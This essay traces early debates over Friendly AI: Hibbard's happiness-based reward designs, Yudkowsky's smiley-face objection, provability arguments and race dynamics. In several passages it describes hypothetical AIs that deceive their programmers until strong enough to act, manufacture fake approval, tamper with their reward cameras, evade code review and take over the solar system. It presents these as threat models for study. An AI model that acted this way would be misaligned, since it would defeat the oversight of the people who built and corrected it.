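Yudkowsky warned in a footnote that the story might be apocryphal, and it almost certainly is. The pseudonymous writer Gwern traced it through many contradictory versions in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, including ones in which the network learns the angle of the shadows or how the film was developed. Gwern concluded that it probably grew out of a question the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a 1960s conference. The kind of error it describes is real, though Gwern thinks the story exaggerates how much it matters in modern systems. In 2016 researchers deliberately trained a network to tell wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, to see whether people would notice.

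Yudkowsky then applied the story to Hibbard's plan. A network trained to recognise smiling people might also respond to a tiny picture of a smile. He asked whether a superintelligence rewarded by that network would tile the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

### Two rules that fit the same childhood

The argument depends on whether the machine's early lessons could have separated the rule its teachers had in mind from some other rule, not on whether the smiley faces look much like people. For example, the intended rule might be "a person is happy" and the other rule "a smile shape is present". If experts had already taught the machine to ignore polite smiles, the remaining smile shape would be one that faces make only in real happiness, so lessons from faces might not separate the two rules.

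| What the machine does | Is a person happy? | Is a smile shape present? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells a good joke | Yes | Yes |
| Burns the dinner | No | No |
| Finds a lost dog | Yes | Yes |
| Fills a planet with plastic smiles | No | Yes |

A weak machine can do only the first three things, and the two rules give the same answer in each of them, so its teachers' corrections don't favour either rule. A lesson changes the odds between two rules only if one predicts the teacher's response better than the other. If the odds start at 3 to 1 in favour of the smile shape, they are still 3 to 1 after 10,000 lessons.

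On 6 June 2006, Yudkowsky wrote to Hibbard that it would be too late to correct a machine by the time it could cover the galaxy with smiley faces, because the smiles would vastly outnumber people's "frantic frowns".

Teachers could show the machine a plastic smile and withhold the reward before it ever misbehaves. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), a page he posted in response to the chapter, Hibbard noted that even simple neural networks can learn to tell smiley faces from human ones. Training with the plastic smile would eliminate the smile-shape rule, but other wrong rules would remain, such as "a smile shape is present on living skin".

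Yudkowsky argued in *Magical Categories*, an essay of August 2008, that labeled examples alone cannot determine how a machine will classify pictures it has not been shown. A strip of three pixels, each black or white, can show 8 different pictures, and there are 2⁸, or 256, ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. If a teacher labels five of the pictures, the other three can still be sorted in 2³, or 8, ways. Yudkowsky's own example was an image 256 pixels on each side, which can show 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ different pictures. The number of ways to sort those is 2 raised to that number. A teacher could label only a tiny fraction of the pictures, and how the machine classifies the rest depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some rules to others.

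People have such tendencies too, and share most of them with each other, which is why a child can learn "dog" from a few examples. So although the lessons alone can't make a machine choose a good rule from the many possible ones, it doesn't follow that the machine will choose a bad one.

Some cases are hard even for the teachers. Yudkowsky gave the example of Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support became the subject of a national dispute. A machine could study every living and dead person in ancient Greece without learning whether it was murder to switch off her life support, because nobody there had faced the question. He also argued that an AI that recognised human smiles perfectly still wouldn't be safe, because once it was powerful enough, it would wire people's faces into permanent smiles.

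A reader of the essay thought Yudkowsky made the AI's early behavior sound too innocent. If an AI wants as many smiles as possible, the few it can get from its programmers count for little compared with the number it could manufacture later. Once it understood this, it would behave well mainly to deceive them until it could act. Yudkowsky had already described such an AI in 2003, one that waits until it can win.

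### Hibbard's defence in 2006

Hibbard had objected to the draft chapter on 5 June. He had never said that his machines would use neural networks like the army's. He argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, engineers could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and that pictures of smiley faces wouldn't fool it. He also complained that the chapter attacked a design he had replaced.

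Hibbard had published the replacement in 2004, with two sets of learning processes that would run continuously. The first would learn to recognise people and their happiness, and its reward would be agreement from the people it currently recognised. The second would learn how to behave, and its reward would be human happiness as the first currently recognised it. For example, the machine might classify an old man as happy in his new flat because he smiles when it speaks to him. If he then says he is lonely, the first set would revise its model of happiness, and the second might start arranging visits from his friends.

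This improves on the 2001 plan because people can keep correcting the recogniser after the machine has matured. But Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference. He argued that if a machine built to seek smiles might manufacture smiles, one built to seek agreement might manufacture agreement, for instance with tiny loudspeakers playing "Yes! Good job!"

In the 2004 design, the recogniser also determines who judges it. Suppose it recognises 1,000 people and then mistakenly accepts 9,000 talking dolls as people. Nine tenths of the agreement it receives then comes from the dolls, which will agree that dolls are people. Hibbard could have reduced this danger by making the machine ask its existing judges before accepting a new kind of judge. But a machine that gains from agreement could get more of it by wording the question misleadingly.

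Hibbard then pressed Yudkowsky to choose. Did he think reinforcement learning must fail to produce intelligence, or that it could produce intelligence but must fail to produce friendliness? The tank story was a failure of intelligence. The smiley-face story, he complained, combined a machine of enormous intelligence with one absurdly stupid part. He asked for a fairer test, against a superintelligence that

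- recognised people and their emotions as accurately as any human, and kept relearning how to do it as people changed;
- gave the dead the lowest possible score for happiness, so that it had no reason to kill unhappy people;
- combined people's scores in a way, such as averaging, that gave it no reason simply to increase or reduce their number;
- gave unhappiness more weight than happiness;
- modelled what produced long-term happiness in each person; and
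- modelled how people affected one another's happiness.

Scoring the dead as 0 fixes the fault in the example of the ten people. If the unhappy tenth person dies, their score drops from 2 to 0 and the average falls from 7.4 to 7.2. Yudkowsky dismissed the whole list as "Rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic". That was too harsh, since a machine that recognised people and happiness correctly would be much safer with the other five conditions than without them. But those five wouldn't help a machine acquire the right idea of a happy person, because they only govern what it does with the idea it has.

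Yudkowsky gave his fullest answer on 12 June, writing that telling two things apart is different from classifying them. Any program can tell a photograph of a smiley face from one of a smiling woman, because the pixels differ, but neither photograph shows whether the two belong in the same class. He imagined researchers who wanted a program to recognise cloudy days, trained it on the army's photographs and labels, and found that it had learned to recognise tanks. They would call the program stupid for making the distinction the army wanted. A larger brain wouldn't help, he argued, because the examples don't show which distinction the researchers want.

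Hibbard replied on 15 June that people supply this information to one another all the time. They agree on most classifications, which is how they understand each other, and almost everyone agrees that a smiley face isn't a human being. A sufficiently intelligent machine, he argued, would learn to classify as people do if it were rewarded for agreeing with them. He added that reinforcement learning was a way of stating a problem, not a particular method of solving it, and that evolution and science were both examples, so one bad program couldn't refute the whole approach.

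Hibbard conceded more than his tone suggested. He now rejected the hard-wired recogniser and said he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from his 2001 article, though he still wasn't certain that the recogniser would lead to disaster. He didn't think anyone could prove that a machine would stay friendly for ever. He wrote that his newer ideas were more likely to work, and that no one could expect much more assurance than that.

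### Whether the machine would know and whether it would care

Hibbard and Yudkowsky disagreed about both whether a superintelligence would know that its makers didn't want smiley faces and whether it would act on that knowledge. Hibbard thought it obviously would know, and Yudkowsky's published chapter doesn't deny it. But the machine could know this and still not act on it, just as a salesman whose bonus depends on the number of contracts he signs may know that his employer wants customers who can pay and still sign up customers who can't.

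Yudkowsky thought people confused the two because they imagined the AI reading its program and handing it back if it contained a mistake. He wrote in the chapter, "The code *is* the AI." Programmers joke about a Do-What-I-Mean instruction, which would make a computer do what they intended instead of what they wrote. Yudkowsky thought it might be possible to build an AI that cared about its makers' intentions, but that someone would have to design it to do so and Hibbard had not.

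This criticism is hard to answer for the 2001 plan, which fixes a simple machine's model of happiness as the goal of a far more intelligent one. The more intelligent machine can learn everything there is to know about happiness without its reward changing at all. The 2004 plan is harder to dismiss because its recogniser keeps learning, so better knowledge of what people mean by happiness also changes what the machine pursues. Yudkowsky's loudspeakers example shows how this might fail. The plan works only while the machine's reward depends on honest agreement from real people, and a superintelligence might find dishonest agreement easier to get.

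Yudkowsky had the better argument on the third premise. Hibbard gave reasons to expect that a clever machine would end up with the right idea of happiness, but he never explained how its teachers could tell from its behaviour that it had. Yudkowsky also went much further and claimed that Hibbard's design would destroy the world, which his examples don't establish. They show that a fatal rule could fit all the early lessons. How likely a machine would be to learn that rule depends on its inductive bias, which neither man could predict.

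### Hibbard's designs after 2008

By 2012 Hibbard was working on a different kind of goal. *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012) contains letters he exchanged from April to July with Luke Muehlhauser, then the Institute's executive director. Hibbard now saw a fault in reinforcement learning as researchers usually define it, where the machine receives rewards from its surroundings. A machine built to maximize reward may do best by tampering with whatever sends it. His paper *Model-based Utility Functions* proposed that the machine should first learn a model of the world and then use the model to calculate how good things are.

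A machine that gets its reward from a camera pointed at a crowd can earn the maximum forever by taping a picture of happy people over the lens. If it instead judged by its model of the world, it would have no reason to do this, because the picture wouldn't change the crowd in the model. The new design therefore handles faked signals much better than either of the old ones. It still has to identify the happy people in its model, however, and if it counts mannequins as people, it will try to make real mannequins.

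Hibbard thought machines could learn human values too. He considered the Institute "overly pessimistic" because people are good at learning what others value if they spend a long time close to them. Any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity, he wrote, would be intelligent enough to learn human values. He agreed with Muehlhauser that nobody could write those values down accurately. He compared the attempt to work on automatic translation and similar language problems, where programs that learned from real text had done better than rules written by linguists.

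Muehlhauser replied that "capability does not imply motivation". He accepted that a superintelligence could probably learn what people valued, if the idea made sense at all. But he thought getting the first one to serve those values was like getting the first atomic bomb to explode in the shape of an elephant. Yudkowsky had drawn the same distinction less clearly in 2006.

Hibbard then made a more modest argument. He acknowledged that human values are hard to turn into a goal for a machine because people's preferences are inconsistent, propaganda can change them, and some groups want to see others wiped out. But he said that every reasonable person regards human extinction as about the worst thing that could happen, so a range of imperfect ways to combine people's values should all produce a machine that avoids it.

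Muehlhauser answered that most people think some fates are worse than death, and that many would consider human extinction better than the way things are, at least if it caused little suffering. He cited the philosopher David Benatar's book *Better Never to Have Been*. He also asked whether the machine would count as human an infant born without most of its brain, or a copy of somebody's mind running on a computer. Hibbard changed "maximally" bad to "nearly maximal" and said Benatar's book didn't express human values accurately, because natural selection produces creatures that want to live. He didn't take up the question about who counts as human, although his argument depends on it, since a machine that counted mannequins as people could replace everyone on Earth with mannequins and record no extinction.

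Hibbard wrote, "I do not have a proof of a solution to the technical problem," and attributed his disagreement with Muehlhauser to different intuitions. He still worried more that an AI would learn its owners' values accurately and help them dominate everyone else.

People have since argued about what the smiley faces were meant to show. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 seemed to follow instructions and respect moral limits fairly well, and asked whether the Institute's writers should now admit that human values were easier to specify than they had expected. He stressed that he wasn't accusing them of having thought that AIs would fail to understand those values. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to another of his old essays, saying that its point about the complexity of values concerned what an AI would have to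 want, not what it could understand. The texts of 2006 and 2008 give both men some support. Yudkowsky did say that a superintelligence could tell a smiley face from a smile, but he also described the real problem as communicating a category such as "good" to a machine through examples. Language models have made that much easier than he expected, but they haven't settled whether a powerful machine would adopt the category as its goal. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu returned to the wider argument in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (November 2025), a response to a new book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. They complained, much as Goertzel had in 2010, that the argument had no standard version they could answer.

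## Whether a theory of safe goals could come before experiments

If good behaviour in a weak machine can't show that its goals are right, its builders need another way to tell. The Institute wanted to work out in advance a theory of what makes an AI's goals good and keeps them good. Goertzel thought nobody could develop such a theory without studying machines much cleverer than any he had.

### The weather and the chimpanzee

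Goertzel made this argument in an SL4 post that Yudkowsky quoted and answered on 3 May 2002. He wrote that anyone who has worked with complex nonlinear systems knows how hard it is to predict their stability from first principles. (In a nonlinear system, effects aren't proportional to causes, so a small change may have no effect or a very large one.) Heuristic arguments about the stability of weather systems were popular until the 1970s, when the meteorologist Edward Lorenz's earlier work on chaos became well known. Even then, knowing that the weather was partly chaotic didn't let anyone predict how stable a particular weather system would be. Goertzel thought everything people were saying about goal systems was the same kind of heuristic argument, and very likely wrong. He suspected that the real study of goal systems would have to wait for AIs "of, say, chimp intelligence to experiment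 with".

In 1961 Lorenz restarted a computer simulation of the weather from a printout that had rounded 0.506127 to 0.506. Within a few simulated months the new weather looked nothing like the old, even though Lorenz knew every equation in the program. A programmer who understands every line of an AI might likewise be unable to predict its goals after a thousand rewrites.

Yudkowsky insisted that a Friendly AI would be a mind and not a kind of weather, but he also distrusted flattering comparisons with people. A designer who thinks of an AI as an honest accountant might expect it to report its own mistakes. An accountant does this because of her conscience or her fear of an audit, and the AI will do it only if the designer builds something that has the same effect. Once the designer knows what to build, the comparison is no longer useful. Yudkowsky felt that he was in "a horrible double bind"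 when he explained this. People understand Friendly AI most easily in moral terms, but moral arguments affect only an AI that already responds to them, and designers have to create that AI first.

A more direct answer to Goertzel is that people design an AI, unlike the weather, and can choose a design they know how to analyse. This is how engineers can predict the stability of an autopilot. Goertzel doubted that anyone could do the same for a general intelligence, because he believed that intelligence was "all about fluidity and self-organization" and couldn't work by applying fixed rules. If he was right, any machine orderly enough to analyse would be too rigid to be an AGI, but neither man could show whether this was true.

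Yudkowsky's distrust of comparisons also counts against the experiments Goertzel had in mind. An AI of chimpanzee intelligence might keep its goals through a thousand rewrites only because it isn't clever enough to find the rewrite that would change them. Researchers would need some theory to predict which findings would carry over to a more intelligent machine.

Still, Goertzel had some reason to trust experiments, since his prototypes had shown him that an early AGI needs to value its own health. He thought people would need much more experience with AGIs to settle whether to remove that value later. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) again called for research with "primitive" AIs, by which he meant machines much more advanced than any that existed. He wanted this research done before people chose between letting an AI improve itself without limit and installing one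 as a dictator to keep the peace.

The same essay gives a good example of what people can find out without a machine. Goertzel considered telling a future superintelligence to maximise happiness, but saw that this goal might turn the universe into a single wave of bliss with no minds left in it. He added growth, meaning an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns. But people are far from maximally happy, so a universe run on those two principles probably wouldn't keep them. He wrote that humans were "basically begging to be transcended". So he added a third principle, that sentient beings should be free to choose their own destiny.

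Goertzel's proposed rule for conflicts has a similar fault. When two beings want incompatible things, the rule favors the one whose choice leads to more happiness and growth. A superintelligence that wants the land under a city could nearly always claim to be that one. People can find this fault without experiments too. Reasoning alone helps much less with Goertzel's other question, how a good goal would fare inside a mind that keeps changing.

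### Voss and the question of when

The Institute had condensed its advice to AI projects into a set of guidelines, with *Creating Friendly AI* as background. Voss responded with an essay, "SIAI's Guidelines for building 'Friendly' AI", which a short biography, *About Peter Voss*, lists among his writings. Schoon questioned Hibbard's simple values in a post of 14 May 2003, and in the same post he wrote that people shouldn't try to build a mind at all unless they could ensure that it would choose good values for its successors. He attributed this view to Yudkowsky, agreed with it, and noted that Goertzel and Voss opposed it.

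Schoon's account is second-hand and gives Voss's conclusion without his reasons. It indicates that Voss didn't accept such an assurance as a condition of starting work, but not whether he thought it impossible or merely premature. He probably didn't object to theory itself. According to his biography, he considered the philosophy of knowledge crucial to rapid progress in AI and had worked extensively on a rational approach to ethics.

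Schoon suggested that this might be the list's familiar quarrel about "when" to work on Friendliness, not "if". He thought people's positions depended on how cautious they wanted to be and how seriously they took the chance that a danger would arise too quickly for humans to correct. He expected Yudkowsky to explain the details before anyone wrote the first line of code.

When to develop a theory of safe goals depends on how long researchers would have between the first machine worth studying and the first one they couldn't correct. Suppose the second machine is eight times as able as the first, which is three doublings. Researchers would have four and a half years to develop the theory and apply it if ability doubles every 18 months, but only three months if it doubles every month.

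Goertzel could reply that an AI of chimpanzee intelligence can't write software, so its ability would grow only when its programmers improved it, and they could stay at that stage as long as they liked. This reply is good for one patient project but weaker if a rival has a similar machine and doesn't stop.

### What a proof would have to show

Yudkowsky hoped to go beyond a well-tested theory and prove that an AI would keep certain properties, called invariants, through every change it made to itself. Proof was also central to Ben Goertzel's 2010 reconstruction of the Institute's case, in which an advanced AGI without a "provably Friendly architecture" would probably go through a hard takeoff, and the result would probably be disastrous.

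The simplest proof of this kind has two parts. The first version of the AI has the property. It adopts a new version only after proving that the new one also has the property and will apply the same rule to its own successors. Every later version must then have the property, even if nobody examines it.

Testing can't easily give the same assurance. If each rewrite had a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the property, an AI that rewrote itself 1,000 times a day would have about a 63 percent chance of losing it within 1,000 days. Researchers would have to watch about three million rewrites without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the risk was that low. The AI would also be a different machine from the one they tested by the time it made the rewrites that mattered most.

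The method is difficult to apply when one version of the AI has to trust the next. The logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. An AI that reasons within such a system can't prove that its own rules will never lead it to a false conclusion, so it will have trouble approving a successor that relies on the same rules.

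Hibbard doubted the aim of proving that a design would never violate certain invariants. He told Yudkowsky on 15 June 2006 that such a proof seemed hard to reconcile with reinforcement learning. He wrote that effective learning methods tend to use "outside-the-box mechanisms like genetic mutations and inspired, crazy ideas".

A machine can generate crazy ideas and still check each one strictly before accepting it. A program that needs the factors of 8,051 may guess at random until it finds 83 and 97, and a single multiplication then proves the answer. Hibbard's remark, if sound, rules out proof only for an AI that acts on its inspirations without checking them. Multiplication is an easy check, but nobody knew how to check whether a strange new design for a mind would keep its goals. Yudkowsky could also have accepted the remark and drawn the opposite conclusion, since he didn't think reinforcement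 learning was adequate for intelligence.

### Legg's argument from Gödel

Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, attacked the idea of provable Friendliness in two September 2006 blog posts, "Friendly AI is bunk" and "Unprovability of friendly AI". Nintil's *On the possible futility of Friendly AI research*, a 2016 blog essay, reports that Legg thought at the time that he had the sketch of a proof, but that it turned out not to be solid. According to a summary of the argument by a reader of that essay, proving that an AI is both powerful and safe requires proving that it is powerful, and limits of the kind Gödel discovered make that impossible.

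Legg did prove a related result and included it in his doctoral thesis. It concerns programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next digit, and it has two steps.

1. Given any predictor, somebody can write a contrary program that runs the predictor and outputs the opposite of each guess. The predictor then gets every digit wrong. The contrary program is only slightly longer than the predictor. So a predictor that can learn every sequence produced by programs of up to a million lines must itself be about a million lines long, and nobody can shorten it much.
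2. Any consistent system of mathematics has a limit beyond which it can't prove that a particular program is impossible to shorten. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed this in a result closely related to Gödel's. A proof that a certain predictor could learn all those sequences would also prove that nobody could shorten it below about a million lines. Beyond Chaitin's limit, no such proof exists.

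Very powerful predictors therefore exist, but nobody can prove of any particular one that it is that powerful.

This limit applies to proofs that an AI is powerful. As Nintil's reader pointed out, a proof of safety can take the form "if this AI is powerful, then it is safe", which mathematicians can establish without knowing whether the AI is powerful. The reader gave an example from the Institute's later research on programs that can read each other's code. The programs play a game in which each gains by cheating the other, but both lose if both cheat. The researchers proved that a certain program would cooperate with an exact copy of itself. No real computer could run the program in the original proof, but a later paper extended the result to programs that a computer could run. Nintil replied that there was still a big gap between simple agents in a simple game and a full AGI.

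Yudkowsky told people who declared Friendly AI impossible to study the problem in the best available technical detail first, an answer that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy later quoted. He compared their claim to saying that nobody could build a heavier-than-air flying machine or travel to the Moon. The comparison is a good reason to keep trying, but it doesn't show that trying will succeed, because some things really are impossible. Yudkowsky had made that kind of claim himself. In May 2003 he told Hibbard that reasoning outside Bayesian rules, the mathematical rules for weighing evidence, was like a perpetual-motion machine but worse, because the machine was only physically impossible, while non-Bayesian reasoning appeared to be mathematically impossible.

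### From the program to the world

Goertzel argued in a 2006 essay that the complexity of the world limits what anyone can guarantee about an AI. Goertzel and Pitt later listed this among three obstacles to proving that an AI is Friendly. A proof would probably need dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics. It would also need a formal definition of Friendliness, and moral philosophers had long struggled to formalise human morality. If the proof depended on the AI's surroundings, it would need a formal description of those too, and physicists had no complete and consistent theory of the physical world.

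These obstacles affect some proofs much more than others. Suppose an AI manages a town's water supply, with the goal of keeping lead below a safe level.

| What somebody might prove | How people could still come to harm |
|---|---|
| Every new version of the AI will keep its goal. | The goal doesn't mention arsenic. |
| The goal covers everything that makes water safe. | The AI chooses a treatment that corrodes the pipes. |
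| In a certain model of the town, the AI's commands will keep the water safe. | The model leaves out the lead pipes under a school. |

A proof that the AI will keep its goal is about the AI's design, so it doesn't require a description of the town. Goertzel's argument about the complexity of the world, if sound, rules out a guarantee that the real town's water will be safe, but not a proof that the AI will keep trying to make it safe.

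A proof that an AI would keep its goals would be worth having, because an AI that still wants safe water can recover from its mistake by replacing the school's pipes when it finds them, while one that has stopped caring about the water will leave them in place. But the same proof would also mean that an AI that wanted smiley faces would want them forever.

*Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, raised doubts about proofs of a design as well. The proof might contain an error, and Yudkowsky had often written that people should treat even mathematical claims as uncertain. Any AGI built in practice would also have to differ greatly from the theoretical ideal. The post's example was AIXI, the researcher Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. AIXI would need unlimited computing power, and researchers had built only toy versions of it.

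Yudkowsky admired Hutter's AIXI for its precision. He told Hibbard on 6 June 2006 that it was the only AI proposal rigorous enough to stop its inventor from dodging criticism, because anyone with a vaguer plan could always say that the real algorithm wouldn't have the problem. He would have liked to use AIXI in his chapter to illustrate a failure like the one he saw in Hibbard's plan, but explaining it would have taken too much space. AIXI's precision let critics examine it properly on paper, even though nobody could run it. By contrast, builders could run Novamente without anyone being able to say exactly what it would do.

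Goertzel and Pitt concluded that no one could guarantee Friendliness, though they said they would love to be wrong. They wanted AGI software and the theory of AGI ethics to advance together, ideally slowly enough for researchers to revise both at each stage as new data came in. This proposal gives theory a larger role than Goertzel's remark about chimpanzees had suggested. It also assumes that the early stages will reveal the faults that matter later.

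### How Yudkowsky gave up the 2001 design

By the time Legg wrote his posts, Yudkowsky had abandoned the theory that started the dispute. He had begun to reconsider his earlier work within a year and a half of publishing *Creating Friendly AI*. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he recalled that in late 2002 he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and realised what they would really have done.

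In May 2003, Yudkowsky answered Hibbard's complaint about undefined terms by admitting that the theory was incomplete. He agreed that it was "alarming" that he didn't have the full specification, and said he was working on it. He described the missing piece as an account of how moral systems build other moral systems.

The following year, Yudkowsky opened *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* with a warning that it should stay current until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight. He then added a note that the insight had taken two days. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) granted that the new theory no longer relied on undefined words such as "valid" and "good", but he thought it still gave too little weight to politics and introduced new problems.

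In his message of 6 June 2006, Yudkowsky wrote that he no longer held the ideas in *Creating Friendly AI* and had moved on to "different approaches and higher standards". He wouldn't enjoy seeing people quote it as an example of what not to do, but he admitted that it was a legitimate one. Hibbard assumed that he still agreed with some of it. Yudkowsky answered that some of its criticisms of other people's methods still held, remarking that "it is far easier to say what is wrong than what is right". He couldn't think offhand of any positive proposal in it that he would call correct, except perhaps a section that rederived a standard result about the value of information.

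A project that had followed the Institute's advice in 2001 would have built its machine on principles that their author rejected within five years. The builders could say that this was to be expected from a theory developed without building any machines. The Institute could answer that the problem was evidently very hard, and that going ahead with the first plausible design would have been a terrible mistake.

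The builders' case is weaker than it looks, because people could evidently find serious faults in a goal system before building it. Yudkowsky found his mistakes by rereading his old proposals and holding them to a stricter standard, without needing an AI of chimpanzee intelligence. Hibbard gave up his hard-wired recogniser, and Goertzel added choice to happiness and growth, also without testing an AGI. The Institute was therefore right to insist that people look for such faults before building.

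However, arriving at a theory is much harder than finding faults, and the builders' doubts about whether it could be done held up better. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said that his next task was to describe open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, perhaps with a first draft on Facebook. He still hoped to gather people who could map all the remaining theoretical problems. Such slow progress in the twelve years since *Creating Friendly AI* might mean that the problem was hard, or that nobody could state it properly without a machine to study. Nobody could tell which, because the machine that Goertzel wanted to experiment on did not yet exist.

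## Whether projects should go ahead without a finished theory

Someone with a design for an AGI but no theory of safe goals can either keep building or wait. By the end of 2004, Goertzel believed he had such a design and was looking for money to finish it.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Research*, posted to the SL4 list on 22 December, Goertzel (2004) described a drive to raise $80,000 for Novamente. The team wanted Novamente to control a character in a simulated world by the end of 2005, talking to other characters and handling objects. Until then, the project's money had come from a little research funding and sales of ordinary software products, which Goertzel called the wrong way to build a thinking machine. He thought Novamente was almost surely not the best possible design, but it was the only promising one he knew of that had been proposed in detail. He also answered the main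 complaints from readers of his book drafts, who thought the design was too complicated or used the wrong learning methods. None of the complaints he listed concerned the goals Novamente would have once it worked.

### The quarrel over Novamente

In January 2005 Yudkowsky wrote that "if Novamente should ever cross the finish line, we all die". He added that he would already be working for Goertzel if he didn't believe that.

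That month, in *Technical definitions of FAI*, Yudkowsky (2005) also described the assurance he wanted before anyone finished such a machine. He called a model "technical" if it puts nearly all its probability on a small range of outcomes. An engineer has a technical model of a loaded girder if he can predict that it will sag by two to three centimetres, not just that it will probably hold. Yudkowsky wanted a tested model of the AI that put essentially all its probability on Friendly outcomes, as long as the chips worked as designed. Goertzel had nothing like this for Novamente, and Yudkowsky had no design of his own that met the standard.

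An unpredictable machine won't necessarily kill everyone, but in an earlier email debate Yudkowsky had given Goertzel a further reason to fear that it would. He believed that a moral AI had to contain a "critical string", a body of information too long to arise by chance. A random guess at a string of only 100 binary digits would be right about once in 10³⁰ tries. He thought builders could get the string only by transferring it from living people or by recreating the conditions of human evolution in impossible detail. He also thought an AI that merely left people alive would be almost as hard to build as an ideal one.

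Goertzel agreed that AI morality was a deep problem, but said Yudkowsky had published nothing to show that it had no real chance of going right by accident. Yudkowsky conceded this, and said the unpublished theory behind his conclusion would take a book to explain. He asked Goertzel to treat him as a possible expert in a distant field, checking the claims that could be checked and then deciding how far to trust the rest. People often have to judge experts this way, but it was a lot to ask of Goertzel, whose life's work was at stake.

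Yudkowsky's argument rules out only the possibility that an AGI would turn out well by luck. Goertzel planned to teach Novamente its ethics, which is one way of transferring information from living people to an AGI. To conclude that a finished Novamente would kill everyone, Yudkowsky also had to show that this teaching would fail and that the teachers wouldn't notice in time.

### Whether a builder would notice the danger

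Goertzel was less sure of his own approach than Yudkowsky assumed. He accepted that researchers might turn out to need a systematic theory of AGI morality to proceed safely, but he expected to find that out by experimenting with AGI systems.

Yudkowsky replied that a builder without a theory couldn't tell whether he needed one. He imagined a programmer who believes that all morality comes from rational self-interest and that AIs improve only at a steady pace. The programmer builds a completely selfish AI. While it is weak, it relies on him for most of its information, and he punishes it whenever it fails to cooperate. It learns to behave well because doing so serves its interests, as his theory predicts, so each success makes him more confident. Eventually the AI becomes clever enough to see that it would gain more by using people as raw material than by trading with them. It offers to design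 a much better antibiotic if he will let it experiment with proteins, and a year later it has turned the solar system into computing hardware.

Goertzel agreed that this could happen, but said Yudkowsky had given no basis for even roughly estimating how likely it was. Yudkowsky answered that it depended on the kinds of mistakes people make, so nobody could prove it formally. He added that every error about AI morality he had encountered could lead to this kind of failure. That is weak evidence, because he had found the errors in people's arguments and worked out their consequences himself. But his example shows that experience can mislead a builder who relies on it for a warning.

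Yudkowsky then proposed a test in which he would try to show that Goertzel's strategy, applied to Hutter's ideal agent AIXI, would wipe out humanity without Goertzel foreseeing it. If he succeeded, Goertzel would record a "practice loss" and accept that he wasn't yet ready to create an AI beyond the human level. Goertzel answered that he was typing at 90 words a minute between other jobs and had to leave in half an hour for a meeting about funding. He also said that what he noticed about AIXI in a few spare moments revealed little about what his team would notice in Novamente, which they understood far better. Yudkowsky wrote that "I was feeling really tired that day" was one of the most likely epitaphs for the human species.

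Yudkowsky told Goertzel that even a practice loss wouldn't oblige Goertzel to halt work on Novamente. Yudkowsky was then asking him to stop short of a certain level, so they needed a way to recognise that level before a machine passed it.

In 2010 Goertzel suggested that a hard takeoff was very unlikely until a machine had obviously shown the general intelligence of a very bright human. A builder who relied on that criterion could be surprised by a takeoff from a machine with uneven abilities. An AI that talked like a ten-year-old but programmed better than its makers would not meet Goertzel's criterion, yet it would already have the skill that Yudkowsky expected to set off a takeoff.

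Goertzel once suggested making the first Novamente a kind of oracle with a single top-level goal, and he later wanted people closely involved in the early stages of self-improvement. Such safeguards are useful only if builders adopt them before the AI can get round them. A project could avoid having to judge the AI's ability by setting a simpler rule, such as letting the AI change its own code only after outsiders had reviewed the change. That would work as long as the AI couldn't write a new program and run it somewhere else. The rule would also slow the project down, which is hard to accept for anyone who thinks a rival is close behind.

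### The less careful rival

Yudkowsky wrote in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that when he was still ignorant of the dangers, only one rule could have saved him: not to proceed until he knew positively that the ground was safe. He argued that clever reasons for stepping where there may be a landmine don't affect the mine. He suspected that AGI researchers found the prospect of losing a race to rivals much more real than the prospect of killing six billion people. A researcher who admitted he wasn't ready to write code also lost standing among his colleagues.

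Shane Legg disagreed in the comments. He thought that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things, and that solving it would take longer than building the first powerful AGI. He thought somebody else would probably finish first, because the Institute was a small group working on a harder version of the problem with fewer methods. Most of the AI researchers he talked to thought AGI safety was nuts. If one of them was going to build a superintelligence, he would rather it be one that "will only probably kill us" than one that almost certainly would.

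Yudkowsky replied that even the most careful project in the world could kill everyone if it wasn't careful enough. He also didn't think anyone could add Friendliness to a finished AGI as a separate module, because it affected the design of the whole machine.

Some invented figures show what Legg and Yudkowsky disagreed about. Suppose a careful group has one rival, whose machine would certainly be disastrous.

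| What the careful group does | Chance it finishes first | Chance its machine is safe | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes ahead, if hurried work has a fair chance | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Goes ahead, if hurried work has almost no chance | 50% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Waits for a theory | 10% | 90% | 9% |

Legg's advice is slightly better than waiting if hurried work has a fair chance of being safe. If hurried work has almost no chance of being safe, as Yudkowsky believed, waiting is 180 times better, even though the group will probably lose the race. A group also gains nothing by coming first unless its machine would be safer than its rival's. Most groups probably think their own machine would be safer, and each group that speeds up gives the others a reason to do the same.

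Goertzel also joined the discussion, in a friendlier tone. He pointed out that trying to understand AGI before writing code already had a name, "theoretical AI research", and he was glad somebody was doing it. He thought that if a practical project such as his own made the breakthrough, people like Yudkowsky would be well placed to advise on what to do next. Their advice would help only if there was time to take it after the breakthrough.

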